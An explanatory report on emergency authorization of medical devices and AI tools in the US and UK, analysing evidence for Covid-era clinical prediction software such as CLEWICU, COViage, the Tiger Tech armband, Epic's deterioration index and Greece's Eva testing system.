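Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, sets the rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, which Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to National Law Review, the minimum practices for these systems include testing before deployment, impact assessments, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An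 agency must stop or pause any high-impact system that does not comply.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular system by finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The waiver doesn't require a declared emergency. An agency could argue that testing a benefits or screening tool would hold up critical work during a disaster, and it could make the same argument during routine operations.

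A company that wants to sell a product under an EUA has to convince the FDA. Under M-25-21, the agency that wants a tool also decides whether the tool can skip its tests. The agency's chief AI officer makes that decision, and MeriTalk reported that a White House fact sheet recast these officers as "change agents and AI advocates" rather than officials "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". They can still refuse a waiver, but an advocate has less reason to.

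The main check on waivers is that agencies must disclose them publicly, as well as track them and report them to OMB. Agencies also had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they followed the minimum practices, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Each agency publishes its own waivers and justifications, so finding the total requires checking every agency. It is still unclear how often agencies have used waivers, and for which systems.

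### Exceptional use authorization in the UK

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can let a manufacturer supply a device without the UKCA or CE mark, which shows that a product meets British or EU requirements. The power belongs to the health secretary, but the MHRA confirmed in a freedom of information response that the agency exercises it. Civil servants can therefore decide without waiting for a minister to declare an emergency.

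MHRA's *Exceptional Use Authorisation* requires an applicant to show that there is an immediate clinical need and that a conformity-marked alternative either does not exist or is in disrupted supply. The manufacturer must submit clinical evidence for the intended use, explain which essential requirements the device does not yet meet, and provide a plan for either meeting them or withdrawing the device when the authorization ends. A technical assessor and a clinician review the application separately before a senior officer considers their recommendations.

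The MHRA asks whether there is sufficient evidence to support safe supply. It has no fixed phrase like "may be effective", so its assessors can demand more evidence for a riskier device. It also asks for evidence of the financial burden on the health service if the device is not used. That burden doesn't affect whether the device is safe, although a shortage of money can harm patients too.

Authorized manufacturers report every month on supplies, complaints, adverse events and progress towards certification. They normally supply only the National Health Service, other publicly funded health bodies and social care, which limits how far an unproven device can spread and makes it easier to trace.

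The public learns less about emergency authorizations in Britain than in the United States. The FDA has to publish its reasons for each authorization and may include a summary of the data. The MHRA lists the manufacturer, the device, a reference number and the dates, and removes each entry two months after the authorization expires, so the list would give an outside expert little basis for challenging a decision.

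### How an emergency ends

Section 564 sets no end date for an emergency use authorization (EUA), but the FDA must review each one "periodically". Once an EUA has lasted more than a year, HHS must tell the manufacturer in writing what stands in the way of approval and what each side should do about it. The EUA continues even if those obstacles remain.

Emergency permission for Covid-19 tests will have lasted nearly seven years when it ends in December 2026. HHS declared emergency use justified for the tests on February 4, 2020, and added respirators, other medical devices and drugs in March. The separate public health emergency expired on May 11, 2023, but the emergency use authorizations (EUAs) did not depend on it. The HHS secretary found on June 29, 2026 that circumstances no longer justified emergency use of tests and other devices, according to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations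 (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026). The declarations for those products end on December 26, 2026, more than three and a half years after the public health emergency expired. The declaration for drugs and biological products, including vaccines, ends on June 29, 2027, according to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026).

The argument for letting emergency permissions last so long is that hospitals may depend on a ventilator or test that has no other authorization, and an abrupt end would take it away before a replacement arrived. HHS gave device makers 180 days' notice so that they could seek normal approval. Even after December 26, the FDA does not intend to object to continued distribution of a device if the agency accepted the manufacturer's marketing application before that date and has not yet decided on it.

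Another argument comes from rare diseases. Emergency use authorizations for MERS and Ebola tests, issued under declarations from 2013 and 2014, are still in force. The United States seldom has patients with either infection, so manufacturers would struggle to collect the data for normal clearance, and laboratories would want the tests if an outbreak began. Still, one rapid Ebola test received ordinary marketing permission in 2019.

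The FDA kept issuing new emergency use authorizations (EUAs) for Covid-19 tests even though there were plenty of patients to study them on. FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19; Availability* (2026) announced another batch in January 2026. The batch included combined Covid-19 and influenza tests first authorized in June 2024 and February 2025, according to PRIA's *FDA Greenlights More Emergency Devices for Ongoing COVID Fight*. Other Covid-19 tests had passed normal review by then. An EUA requires that no alternative exist, but the FDA could still authorize the new tests, partly because it can treat an approved product as unavailable when supplies fall short, or as inadequate for some patients.

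A temporary standard risks becoming the normal one. A company that can sell its product under an EUA has less reason to pay for stronger studies, and a competitor that has already paid for them gains less from having done so. The temporary licence that Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed would lapse by default, whereas under section 564 an official has to decide to end the permission and may face complaints from manufacturers and hospitals.

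British authorizations expire unless the MHRA extends them, which puts the burden on the manufacturer. The regulator often extends them. The change log of MHRA's *Medical devices given exceptional use authorisations* (2020) records repeated extensions for an infusion pump cable with a reference number from 2022, the latest running to October 2025. But software that read the results of home Covid-19 tests moved to the expired list once its authorizations ran out.

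Britain has meanwhile extended the emergency model to ordinary times. The MHRA says that exceptional use is "not an alternative route to the UK market", but MHRA's *The IDAP Unmet Clinical Need Authorisation (UCNA)* describes a pathway for innovative devices based on the same principle, with a time limit and required progress towards full compliance. This may be a sensible way to help patients who have no other option, but it also allows a device to reach them before certification without a sudden emergency.

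It is reasonable to give existing products time to obtain approval so that supply isn't interrupted, but continuity of supply is a poor reason to authorize new products years after the crisis. Regulators could stop accepting new products once normal review is workable again and set an end date for existing emergency authorizations. If hospitals have kept practicing their old routines, the supply argument is even weaker for most AI tools, because software has no stock to use up and no factories to convert.

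## What do the FDA's emergency authorization records show?

Most products the FDA authorized for emergency use in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic had little high-quality evidence behind them. *Emergency Use Authorizations of COVID-19-Related Medical Products* (Moshkovits and Shepshelovich, 2022) examined 393 emergency use authorizations that the agency issued between January 1, 2020 and January 22, 2021, covering 329 diagnostic tests, 54 other medical devices and 10 drugs or vaccines.

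Drugs and vaccines, the smallest group, had the best evidence. According to CIDRAP's *Most COVID-related EUAs backed by low-quality data, review finds*, the support for seven of the 10 came largely from randomized trials. Of the tests, 254 rested mainly on comparison with tests that the FDA had already authorized, and 47 on laboratory studies. For 32 of the 54 devices, the researchers found no supporting evidence specified, and for another 20 only laboratory data. They worked from the FDA's website, so the agency may have seen data that it did not publish, but a hospital considering one of those 32 devices could not have checked such data.

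Comparing a new test with an older one is quick, but it can hide errors that both tests make. Suppose the older test misses one infection in five. If the new test misses the same infections, its manufacturer can still truthfully report 100% agreement. Moshkovits and Shepshelovich therefore regarded the true sensitivity and specificity of many Covid-19 tests as only estimates.

By October 1, 2021, the FDA had revoked 17 of the authorizations (4%), after a median of 230 days. The remaining products may not all have worked. The FDA could act only on problems it knew about, and for many products nobody was collecting the data that would have revealed them.

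Moshkovits and Shepshelovich thought it was reasonable to accept weak data at the beginning of a pandemic, when doctors urgently need tests. They wanted the FDA to consider a higher standard once several tests were on the market, and to resist political pressure to authorize products without good clinical data. Their argument makes sense in terms of expected benefit, because a mediocre test can save lives when no other test exists, but it adds little once many others are available and can still mislead the people who take it.

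### Antibody tests on sale without review

The 393 authorizations do not include products that the FDA let companies sell without authorization. Antibody tests, also called serology tests, were the largest such case. They detect signs of a past infection in the blood but cannot diagnose a current one.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) describes how the FDA came to allow the use of Covid-19 tests it had not yet authorized. Until February 29, 2020, the only authorized test was one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that many laboratories could not use. That day, the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to use their own diagnostic tests as soon as they had validated them and notified the agency. They then had 15 business days to request an emergency use authorization. On March 16, the FDA offered commercial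 manufacturers of diagnostic tests the same arrangement.

The FDA went further for antibody tests and never required developers to request an EUA. They had to validate the test, notify the FDA and supply certain information with the product. The FDA had too few reviewers for everything and wanted them to work on diagnostic tests. It thought antibody tests would mainly help scientists study the disease, and it tried to prevent misuse by limiting the policy to certain qualified laboratories.

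By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market. Some performed poorly, and some manufacturers falsely claimed that their tests could diagnose Covid-19 or had FDA approval. The FDA warned clinicians not to use antibody tests for diagnosis and arranged for the National Cancer Institute to evaluate tests in its own laboratories. On May 4, seven weeks after introducing the policy, the FDA reversed it. By then the agency had reviewed only 12 of the tests on sale. Commercial manufacturers now had to request an EUA within 10 business days or stop distributing their tests, but those that applied could keep selling while they waited for a decision.

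By November 2020, the FDA had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of tests allowed on the market. During 2020 it also issued import alerts for nearly 80 tests from foreign manufacturers. By early 2021, it had found that two-thirds of the EUA requests for tests that the National Cancer Institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data. FDA officials later called the March policy "flawed".

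The FDA had judged the tests expecting them to be used for research. Once they were on sale, clinicians and others used them, or considered using them, for other purposes. The same could happen with an AI tool that a regulator allows because its role seems minor.

Diagnostic tests had problems too, even though their developers eventually had to apply for review. Of the first seven laboratories to use the February policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three had problems with their test's design or validation. The FDA later analysed 125 EUA requests for laboratory-developed tests and found such problems in 82. A poor validation study does not prove that a test gives wrong results. But patients could receive a test's results for weeks or months before the FDA reviewed it, and during that time the developer had no duty under an EUA to report performance problems.

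The FDA also kept this arrangement long after tests had stopped being scarce. On September 30, 2021, the policy covered 370 tests that the FDA had not yet reviewed, according to *COVID-19* (2022), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. FDA officials told the auditors that the risks had begun to outweigh the benefits as the number of unreviewed tests grew. The agency began phasing out the policy only in November, and by the end of the year it had authorized more than 400 tests and sample collection devices.

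GAO recommended that the FDA decide in advance when it would start and stop tolerating unreviewed tests in an emergency. The FDA agreed, and in May 2024 it published draft guidance on the factors it would consider. The draft provides for periodic reviews of any policy of tolerating such tests. As of February 2025, GAO considered its recommendation only partly met.

### The FDA's defence

The FDA defends its emergency authorizations mainly on the grounds of speed. Its *Emergency Use Authorization Assessment* credits the EUA process with getting Covid-19 tests into use in weeks, when the normal standard might have required months or years. This is a strong argument for diagnostic tests in the spring of 2020, because people who did not know they were infected could pass on the virus, and a test with some errors could still prevent many infections.

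Developers also had trouble meeting a higher standard. In a survey by the HHS Office of Inspector General, 173 of the 226 developers that had tried to get material to validate their tests found it at least somewhat challenging. The FDA responded by letting developers use fewer patient samples and more "contrived" ones, which laboratories make by adding material such as inactivated virus to human specimens. Contrived samples are less reliable than patient samples, but one reviewer told the inspector general's staff that "at the beginning of an outbreak we do have to compromise." The agency authorized 59 tests under these looser requirements.

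In May 2020, when patient samples had become easier to get, the FDA began recommending them again. It also sent standard material to developers of molecular tests, which detect the virus's genes, so that laboratories could compare the tests. For these tests, the agency raised the standard as conditions improved, roughly as Moshkovits and Shepshelovich later recommended.

Raising the standard could create extra work for developers. The FDA revised one of its application templates six times by the end of May, and a developer that had followed an old version might have to repeat its experiments. Of the 237 developers that answered the survey, 153 found it challenging or somewhat challenging to adapt to changing requirements. A regulator could reduce this problem by announcing at the start which event will trigger the higher standard, such as the arrival of enough patient samples.

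The number of applications was another constraint. The FDA's microbiology staff normally handle about 100 applications for diagnostic tests a year. In the spring of 2020, the agency received more than 100 requests for emergency use authorization a month for three months in a row. One lead reviewer estimated that 80% of them needed revision. In May, the FDA began prioritizing the most useful tests and turning away incomplete applications.

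These pressures explain why the FDA could not review every antibody test at once, but they don't justify letting manufacturers skip review indefinitely. The National Cancer Institute's evaluations offered another way to save reviewers' time, because one laboratory could test many products by the same method. The FDA now suggests that the government set up such a service before the next outbreak. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy the FDA hired to assess its response, also recommended a framework for validating tests for new pathogens.

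### Three AI tools for hospitals

The FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* (2023) lists four devices that use machine learning. Three help hospitals find patients at risk, and the fourth screens people at entrances. Each went through an FDA review, unlike the antibody tests, but the evidence for the devices varied greatly.

The FDA first authorized the ECG Low Ejection Fraction Tool (ELEFT) on May 11, 2020, at the request of Eko Devices (FDA, 2023). The software analyses a 10-second electrocardiogram and predicts whether the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat, a possible sign of heart failure. Covid-19 can damage the heart, but hospitals could not give every patient an echocardiogram, the ultrasound scan that measures pumping directly. Doctors could use ELEFT on adults with confirmed or suspected Covid-19 to find those who needed a scan and might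 otherwise not get one.

FDA's fact sheet for clinicians, *Emergency Use of the ELEFT During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023), contains a warning about false results but no sample size or accuracy figures, so a doctor could not learn from it how often to expect an error. Its instructions limited the harm from false alarms by requiring doctors to confirm a positive result before treating anyone. Doctors were also not to use ELEFT in place of a scan that a patient already needed.

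Better evidence came later. In March 2023, the FDA reissued the authorization to another company, Anumana, and that September it gave ordinary clearance to Anumana's algorithm for the same task (FDA, 2023). *Anumana’s ECG-AI LEF device receives clearance to detect LEF* (Dharma, 2023) reports that the company had validated the algorithm on 16,000 patients at several sites. In March 2024, the FDA cleared a different Eko product, also called ELEFT, that uses heart sounds as well as an electrocardiogram. Innolitics reports a sensitivity of 74.7% and a specificity of 77.5% for that product, but those figures do not apply to the tool the FDA authorized in 2020.

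The Israeli company CLEW Medical designed **CLEWICU** to warn intensive care staff up to eight hours before a patient needs a breathing tube (respiratory failure) or drugs to support the heart or blood pressure (hemodynamic instability). Based on past patient records and tests of how staff used the software, the FDA concluded on May 26, 2020, that it "may be effective" for spotting Covid-19 patients who were about to deteriorate (FDA, 2020).

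CLEW built and tested the models in its CLEWICU system without data from Covid-19 patients. According to FDA's *Emergency Use of the CLEWICU System During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), the company built the models on data collected at two Massachusetts hospitals between 2006 and 2017, then tested them on data collected at two hospitals in another health system from December 2019 to March 2020. This external validation was better evidence than many products had, but it could not show whether the models worked for a new disease.

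For respiratory failure, the software had a sensitivity of 53.7% and a positive predictive value of 4.7%. It missed nearly half the cases and raised about 20 false alarms for every correct one. For hemodynamic instability, the figures were 56.9% and 18.5%. The fact sheet does not give the number of cases, but its percentages and margins of error are consistent with 54 cases of respiratory failure, of which the software predicted 29.

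In its authorization letter, the FDA nevertheless named fewer false alarms among the likely benefits. Ordinary bedside monitors also raise many false alarms, so CLEWICU might still have been an improvement, but neither the letter nor the fact sheet compares the two. Twenty false alarms may be tolerable if each one only sends a nurse to look at a patient, but they would do far more harm if they led doctors to insert breathing tubes early.

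The software also needed complete records. *CLEWICU* (2020), CLEW Medical's instructions for use, shows that sensitivity for respiratory failure fell to 25.9% when only 26 of 80 possible kinds of patient data were available. Staff on an overloaded ward may record less than usual, and the tool would then miss the most patients when the hospital was busiest.

A week after the authorization, CLEW asked to correct its validation results, and the FDA (2020) accepted the changes on June 30. MedTech Dive had earlier reported that 5.5% of the patients flagged for respiratory failure went on to need a breathing tube; the later fact sheet put the figure at 4.7%. The difference is small, but the FDA had granted the authorization before the company found the error.

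The FDA waived its manufacturing-quality rules for CLEWICU. The agency required the company to report adverse events, and it required hospitals to train staff and keep records of use. It did not require a study of Covid-19 patients. In February 2021, CLEW Medical (2021) announced ordinary clearance for predicting hemodynamic instability, the task the software had performed better. The announcement described the respiratory model only as having an emergency use authorization.

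Dascena's **COViage** software had the advantage of having been tested on Covid-19 patients. The FDA (2020) authorized it on September 24, 2020 for adults in hospital with a confirmed infection. It uses age, sex and five vital signs to predict whether a patient will need a ventilator, or drugs to support the heart or blood pressure, at any point during the stay. It never updates a prediction, so the result can go out of date as the patient's condition changes.

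Dascena validated COViage on patients admitted between March 1 and June 3, 2020, to three hospitals that had not supplied training data. FDA's *COViage Instructions for Use* gives a sensitivity of 72.0% and a specificity of 50.9% for predicting the need for a ventilator. It does not state the sample size, but the percentages and their margins of error fit a group of 186 patients, 25 of whom needed a ventilator. In a group of that size, the software would have marked 97 patients as high-risk, 18 of whom needed a ventilator. Among 97 patients picked at random, about 13 would have needed a ventilator.

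Patients marked high-risk therefore had a 19% chance of needing a ventilator, compared with 13% for all patients and 8% for those not marked high-risk. The result was somewhat informative, but a tool that marks half of all patients as high-risk would be little help to a hospital with too few intensive care beds. The results for heart and blood pressure drugs were similar. They are consistent with a group of 165 patients in which the software marked 83 as high-risk, and 17 of those 83 needed the drugs.

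The FDA's *Emergency Use of the COViage System During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) called the risk of missing a patient low because the software "does not deliver negative alerts". But clinicians see a report that labels each patient "High Risk" or "Not High Risk", and about seven of the 25 patients who needed a ventilator would have been labeled "Not High Risk". The FDA warned that clinicians might rely too much on the results and told them not to base decisions on COViage alone. Like CLEW, Dascena had to report adverse events but did not have to run a follow-up study.

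### The Tiger Tech armband

The fourth device, the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, had by far the best accuracy figures. It is an armband with light sensors that measure blood flow for three to five minutes. A machine learning model then checks the measurements for signs of conditions such as abnormal clotting, which is common in Covid-19. A red light means the model detected such signs, a green light means it did not, and a blue light means the result is inconclusive. Sepsis, cancer and severe allergic reactions can also produce a red light.

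On March 19, 2021, the FDA (2021) authorized trained staff to use the armband on people over five who had no symptoms and had just passed a temperature check. The instructions for using it include a decision tree for admitting people or turning them away. In FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*, the head of the agency's device centre suggested using the armband in places such as schools, workplaces, theme parks, stadiums and airports.

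The main study, done in a hospital, compared the armband with laboratory tests for the virus in 467 people without symptoms. The armband flagged 68 of the 69 people who were infected (a sensitivity of 98.6%) and cleared 376 of the 398 who were not (a specificity of 94.5%). The FDA calls these figures positive and negative "percent agreement" because the laboratory test can also be wrong.

In that study, 68 of the 90 red lights were correct, or 76%. But 15% of the participants were infected, far more than one would expect among healthy people arriving at a theme park. Suppose that 10,000 people pass through an entrance and 1% of them, or 100, are infected:

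Correct red lights = 100 × 0.986 ≈ 99

False red lights = 9,900 × 0.055 ≈ 545

Positive predictive value = 99 ÷ (99 + 545) ≈ 15%

About 85% of the people with a red light would therefore not have the virus. The table repeats the calculation for other infection rates, again for 10,000 people.

| Share infected | Correct red lights | False red lights | Infected people cleared | Share of red lights that are correct |
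|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 549 | 0 | 2% |
| 1% | 99 | 545 | 1 | 15% |
| 5% | 493 | 523 | 7 | 49% |
| 14.8%, as in the hospital study | 1,457 | 469 | 21 | 76% |

A positive predictive value of 15% can be acceptable for a screening aid if a red light leads to a quick laboratory test. A temperature check alone would have let in all 100 infected people, since none of them had a fever, while the armband would stop 99 of them. It would also send 545 uninfected people for unnecessary tests. If no test were available, staff would turn those 545 people away, and some might miss work or school. The FDA said the armband must not be used to diagnose or rule out an infection, and in this example about 85% of the people who got a red light would be uninfected.

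The table's very reassuring result for a green light depends on the 98.6% figure holding elsewhere, and that figure comes from only 69 infected people. A second study, in a school, included seven infected people, and the armband flagged them all. A device that detected only 65% of infections would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging all seven.

The school study is more informative about false alarms. The armband gave no false red lights among 412 uninfected people, whereas the hospital study's error rate would have produced about 23. People in a hospital may be more likely to have the other conditions that cause a red light, which could explain the difference. If 1% of people are infected, nearly 60% of red lights would be correct even with a false alarm rate of 0.7%, which is about the highest rate that fits the school result. The 15% figure may therefore be too low for schools,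 though one small study can't settle that.

The FDA required Tiger Tech to test the armband in real use by comparing 100 consecutive red lights and 1,000 consecutive green lights with same-day laboratory tests, and to submit the results in stages over the first 12 months of distribution. The study would measure the positive predictive value directly and could also reveal a serious loss of sensitivity. If the armband caught only 65% of infections and 1% of people were infected, about four of the 1,000 people with green lights would have the virus, compared with fewer than one if its sensitivity matched the hospital figures.

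CLEWICU and COViage had much weaker results, and neither authorization came with such a requirement. The FDA may have demanded more of Tiger Tech because the armband could reach far more people, or because the agency had learned from the first year of the pandemic. But hospitals already record who needs a ventilator, so CLEW and Dascena could have checked their predictions without an extra test for each patient.

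The FDA says its emergency authorizations for COViage, the armband and other Covid-19 devices end in December 2026. It is unclear whether either manufacturer has applied for ordinary clearance or whether Tiger Tech completed its study.

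## How well did AI tools introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic work?

Researchers published hundreds of AI tools for Covid-19 in the first year of the pandemic, but few came with evidence solid enough for a hospital to rely on. Hospitals also used unpublished tools and older products such as Epic's deterioration index. In Greece, a system for choosing which travellers to test found many more infections than random testing would have. Unlike CLEWICU and COViage, the Epic index and the Greek system did not go through an FDA emergency review.

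### Hundreds of prediction models

The largest review of these tools, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), began in March 2020 and was updated until 2022. The team searched for every model that combined several facts about a person to predict an outcome related to the disease. At least two reviewers extracted the data from each study, and the team rated its risk of bias with a standard checklist. A high risk of bias means that weak methods have probably made a model look better than it is. The model may still work, but its published accuracy is unreliable.

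In the spring of 2020, Wynants and colleagues found 66 Covid-19 models, rated all of them at high or unclear risk of bias, and recommended none for use. By the final update they had screened 126,978 titles and found 412 studies, which described 731 models or tests of models. Laboratory tests for the virus had become easy to get by then, so the team concentrated on the 606 entries for models that predicted who would catch Covid-19 or become seriously ill. It rated 545 of them at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Of the 606 entries, 381 were new models, seven of them at low risk, and the rest were tests of existing models on other patients.

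The most common fault was too little data. The typical model was built with data from 414 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome it was meant to predict. With so few cases, some measurements will match the outcome by chance, and the model will include these coincidences as if they were real patterns. One early model predicted severe disease in children from two blood measurements and got a perfect score. Its developers had only 105 patients, eight of them with severe disease, and tested the model on the same children they used to build it.

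Some teams also left out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. Suppose 100 patients are admitted, and by the last day 10 have died, 30 have gone home and 60 are still on the ward. If the researchers drop those 60, the death rate appears to be 10 in 40, or 25%. If six of the 60 later die, the true rate is 16%. A model trained on the smaller group would overestimate patients' risk of dying.

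Haste explains only part of these problems. Wynants and colleagues acknowledged that the early studies were done under severe time pressure, but for 151 of the 606 entries the only serious problem was the statistical analysis. Those teams had already collected adequate data, so a statistician could have improved their work without making them wait for more patients.

The few sound models mostly used ordinary information. The PRIEST score, for emergency departments, combined vital signs with age, sex and how well the patient normally managed daily life. The four QCovid models predicted hospital admission and death among the British public, but they underestimated the danger to the people at highest risk until researchers adjusted them. The models for the general population had far more data, with a typical sample of more than 1.6 million people.

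Even a sound model could perform worse on new patients. Among studies at low risk of bias, new models had C indexes (the same as AUC for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.77 to 0.93, while existing models tested on new patients scored 0.56 to 0.78. The two ranges cover different models, so the gap does not measure how much any one model's performance fell. All 22 low-risk tests of existing models came from a single study of 411 patients at one British centre.

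### Why the chest-image models failed

Many teams built AI models to diagnose Covid-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans, which hospitals could take even when they were short of laboratory tests. The reported accuracy of the X-ray models was typically 88% to 99%.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers from between January 1 and October 3, 2020 in their search for machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 or predict its course. After a full reading, they considered 319 relevant, but only 61 described their methods well enough to pass a quality check. They judged none of the models in those 61 fit for clinical use. They rejected the other 258 papers for poor documentation rather than poor results, so some of those models may have been good, but a hospital could not have told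 which. A separate review, *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, was only slightly more favourable and rated 12 of 463 papers as mature.

Duplicated images were one reason for the inflated results. More than half of the 61 papers used public collections, and anyone could upload a scan to many of these without proving that the patient had Covid-19. People then merged these collections and released them under new names, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". A team that trained a model on one collection and tested it on another could therefore be testing it on some of the same images. One team reported an external validation on a collection that contained both of the datasets it had used for training.

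Another problem was the choice of comparison patients. In 16 of the 61 papers, the images of people without Covid-19 came from a collection of pneumonia scans from children aged one to five, while the Covid-19 patients were adults. A model could therefore score well by distinguishing small children from adults, which would be useless on an adult ward.

Models can find much subtler differences than age. If the Covid-19 images come from one hospital and the other images from another, any difference between the hospitals will help a model tell the images apart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used techniques that reveal which parts of an image affect a model's answer. They found that recent models relied on such shortcuts instead of signs of disease and did worse in new hospitals. The shortcuts included the letters that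 mark the left or right side of the body, other text and the image's borders, according to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*.

Roberts and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from chest images. A model could still tell which collection an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92, and could "diagnose" Covid-19 with an AUC of 0.68. The model must have based these diagnoses on something other than signs of disease in the lungs.

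Testing a model at another hospital doesn't always reveal that it relies on a shortcut. Staff usually X-ray patients from the front when the patients are too sick to stand for the standard view from behind. A model that links the frontal view with severe disease may seem to work at any hospital that follows the same practice. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that external data alone cannot show that a model relies on real signs of disease. Roberts and colleagues suggested also running models on scans from before the pandemic, since any scan a model labels as Covid-19 must then be a false alarm.

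Most of these models were modest image-recognition networks that researchers had adapted in a few months, so their failures are poor evidence of how well AI can read scans today. But duplicated images and badly chosen comparison patients would distort tests of more capable models too.

### Published models and models in use

The two reviews do not prove that AI failed Covid-19 patients, because neither measured how many of the models hospitals used. Many models would have been hard for anyone but their developers to use. Only about four in ten of the new models in the final review by Wynants and colleagues came in a form that clinicians could apply, such as a web calculator, and only 13 of the 61 imaging papers published their code. A flawed model that no hospital used could not misdirect a patient's care, though it wasted its developers' time and perhaps some reviewers' time.

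Some models that affected patients never appeared in the reviews. Wynants and colleagues knew of models in clinical use that had no scientific publication, and of a web calculator that its developers launched while their paper was still under review. Reuter found that several American hospitals had written their own algorithms. Some predicted who was most likely to test positive when swabs were scarce. Others helped staff decide whom to contact first about antibody treatment, or which patients to monitor at home.

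Outsiders had the least information about the unpublished tools that hospitals used, even though a mistake by one of them could delay a test or a treatment. The reviews of published tools are therefore strong evidence about the quality of pandemic research but only indirect evidence about harm to patients. The unpublished tools may have been better than the published ones, because each hospital could fit a model to its own patients, or they may have had the same faults without anyone pointing them out.

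### Epic's deterioration index

The Epic index reached Covid-19 patients quickly because many health systems already had it installed. According to Epic, more than 50 used it before the pandemic. Epic released an update that helped them measure how well the index worked for Covid-19. It then announced that 21 organisations were using the index for more than 16,000 of these patients, and cited a study at six health systems as evidence that it was effective.

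Epic's index needed checking on Covid-19 patients because it predated the disease. Epic had developed it from the records of patients at three organisations between 2012 and 2016, according to the Michigan study by Singh and colleagues. Doctors did not yet know how Covid-19 usually progressed, and a model built on older diseases might have missed its warning signs. The index ranked Covid-19 patients by risk about as well as it ranked other patients, but at Michigan's high-risk cut-off it missed most of the Covid-19 patients who deteriorated.

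The Epic index was also less accurate at giving early warning than its overall score suggests. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, written by the developers of a competing model called PICTURE, compared the two models in 607 hospital stays by Covid-19 patients. The Epic index had an AUC of 0.803 overall, but only 0.740 for predictions made at least 24 hours before the patient deteriorated. PICTURE had AUCs of 0.849 and 0.808, respectively. The developers had an interest in PICTURE doing better, but the drop in the Epic index matters whichever model is better, because hospitals need a day's warning to find an intensive care bed, and by the last hour nurses can often see that a patient is in danger.

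In the same study, 20.6% of Covid-19 stays involved deterioration, compared with 4.21% of other stays. With the sensitivity and specificity from Michigan, about two-thirds of alarms would be correct at the higher rate, but only about a quarter at the lower one. So a hospital that had chosen its alarm cut-off before the pandemic would have needed to choose it again.

Better models followed, including one from the University of Michigan that Becker's Hospital Review describes in *Michigan Medicine's disease prediction tool outperformed Epic's*. The model used nine facts from a patient's record. Its developers tested it at their own hospital and then at 12 others, on a total of 33,119 Covid-19 patients.

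These studies show how well the index predicted deterioration, but not whether using it saved lives, because none of them compared patients whose doctors saw a score with similar patients whose doctors did not.

### How Eva chose whom to test

Greece, which depends on summer tourism, decided to reopen its borders on July 1, 2020. Hamsa Bastani, a University of Pennsylvania professor who helped design Greece's testing system, told WBUR's *How Greece used AI to reopen its borders and curb COVID* (2022) that the country could no longer bear the economic damage. Greece could not test everyone who arrived, because new laboratory machines would have taken three to six months to obtain and neither the European Union nor Greece's scientific committee had yet approved rapid tests.

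The government first planned to test travellers at random. Instead, from August 6 until about the end of October, it used Eva, a reinforcement learning system, which means one that adjusts its choices according to the results of earlier ones. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, describe a daily cycle:

1. At least 24 hours before arrival, each household filled in a form with its country and region of origin, its members' ages and sexes, and where it would enter Greece.
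2. Eva sorted travellers into types, such as everyone from Madrid, and used recent test results to estimate how many people of each type had the virus.
3. Eva divided the next day's tests at each border point among the types. Most went to the types with the highest estimates, and some went to types with few recent results.
4. Laboratories returned the results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva used them to update its estimates.

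Each traveller received a code on their phone, and border staff scanned it to see whether to send them for a test or let them through, according to *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*.

Testing the less familiar types of traveller was essential. If all the tests had gone to the travellers who seemed most dangerous, within days there would have been no fresh results for anyone else. An outbreak in a region that had seemed fairly safe could then have gone unnoticed for weeks.

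Infection rates were hard to estimate because only one or two travellers in every 1,000 tested positive. If 50 people from a small region were tested, a single infection would give a raw rate of 2%, about ten times the average, and no infections would give a rate of zero. Neither figure is believable from so few people. Eva's designers used a method called empirical Bayes, which moves each estimate towards the average for all travellers, especially when the sample is small. They also used only the last 14 days of results, because older ones no longer reflected the state of the pandemic.

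The designers chose simpler methods so that epidemiologists and officials could follow the reasoning and correct it. They also limited what the form asked. Questions about medical history or jobs might have improved the predictions, but would have been much more intrusive.

### How much Eva helped

In August and September, Eva handled forms from about 41,830 households a day, and Greece ran about 5,400 tests a day, enough for roughly one arrival in six. The designers knew how many infections these tests had found, but to learn whether Eva had helped, they had to estimate how many a different policy would have found with the same number of tests.

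They could do this because Eva had tested some travellers of every type. Suppose that 20,000 people arrive, half of them of a high-risk type and half of a low-risk type, and there are 5,000 tests. Eva uses 4,000 tests on the high-risk travellers and finds 40 infections. It uses the other 1,000 on the low-risk travellers and finds two. Random testing would have covered about 2,500 people of each type, so the expected number of infections is:

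(2,500 ÷ 4,000) × 40 + (2,500 ÷ 1,000) × 2 = 25 + 5 = 30

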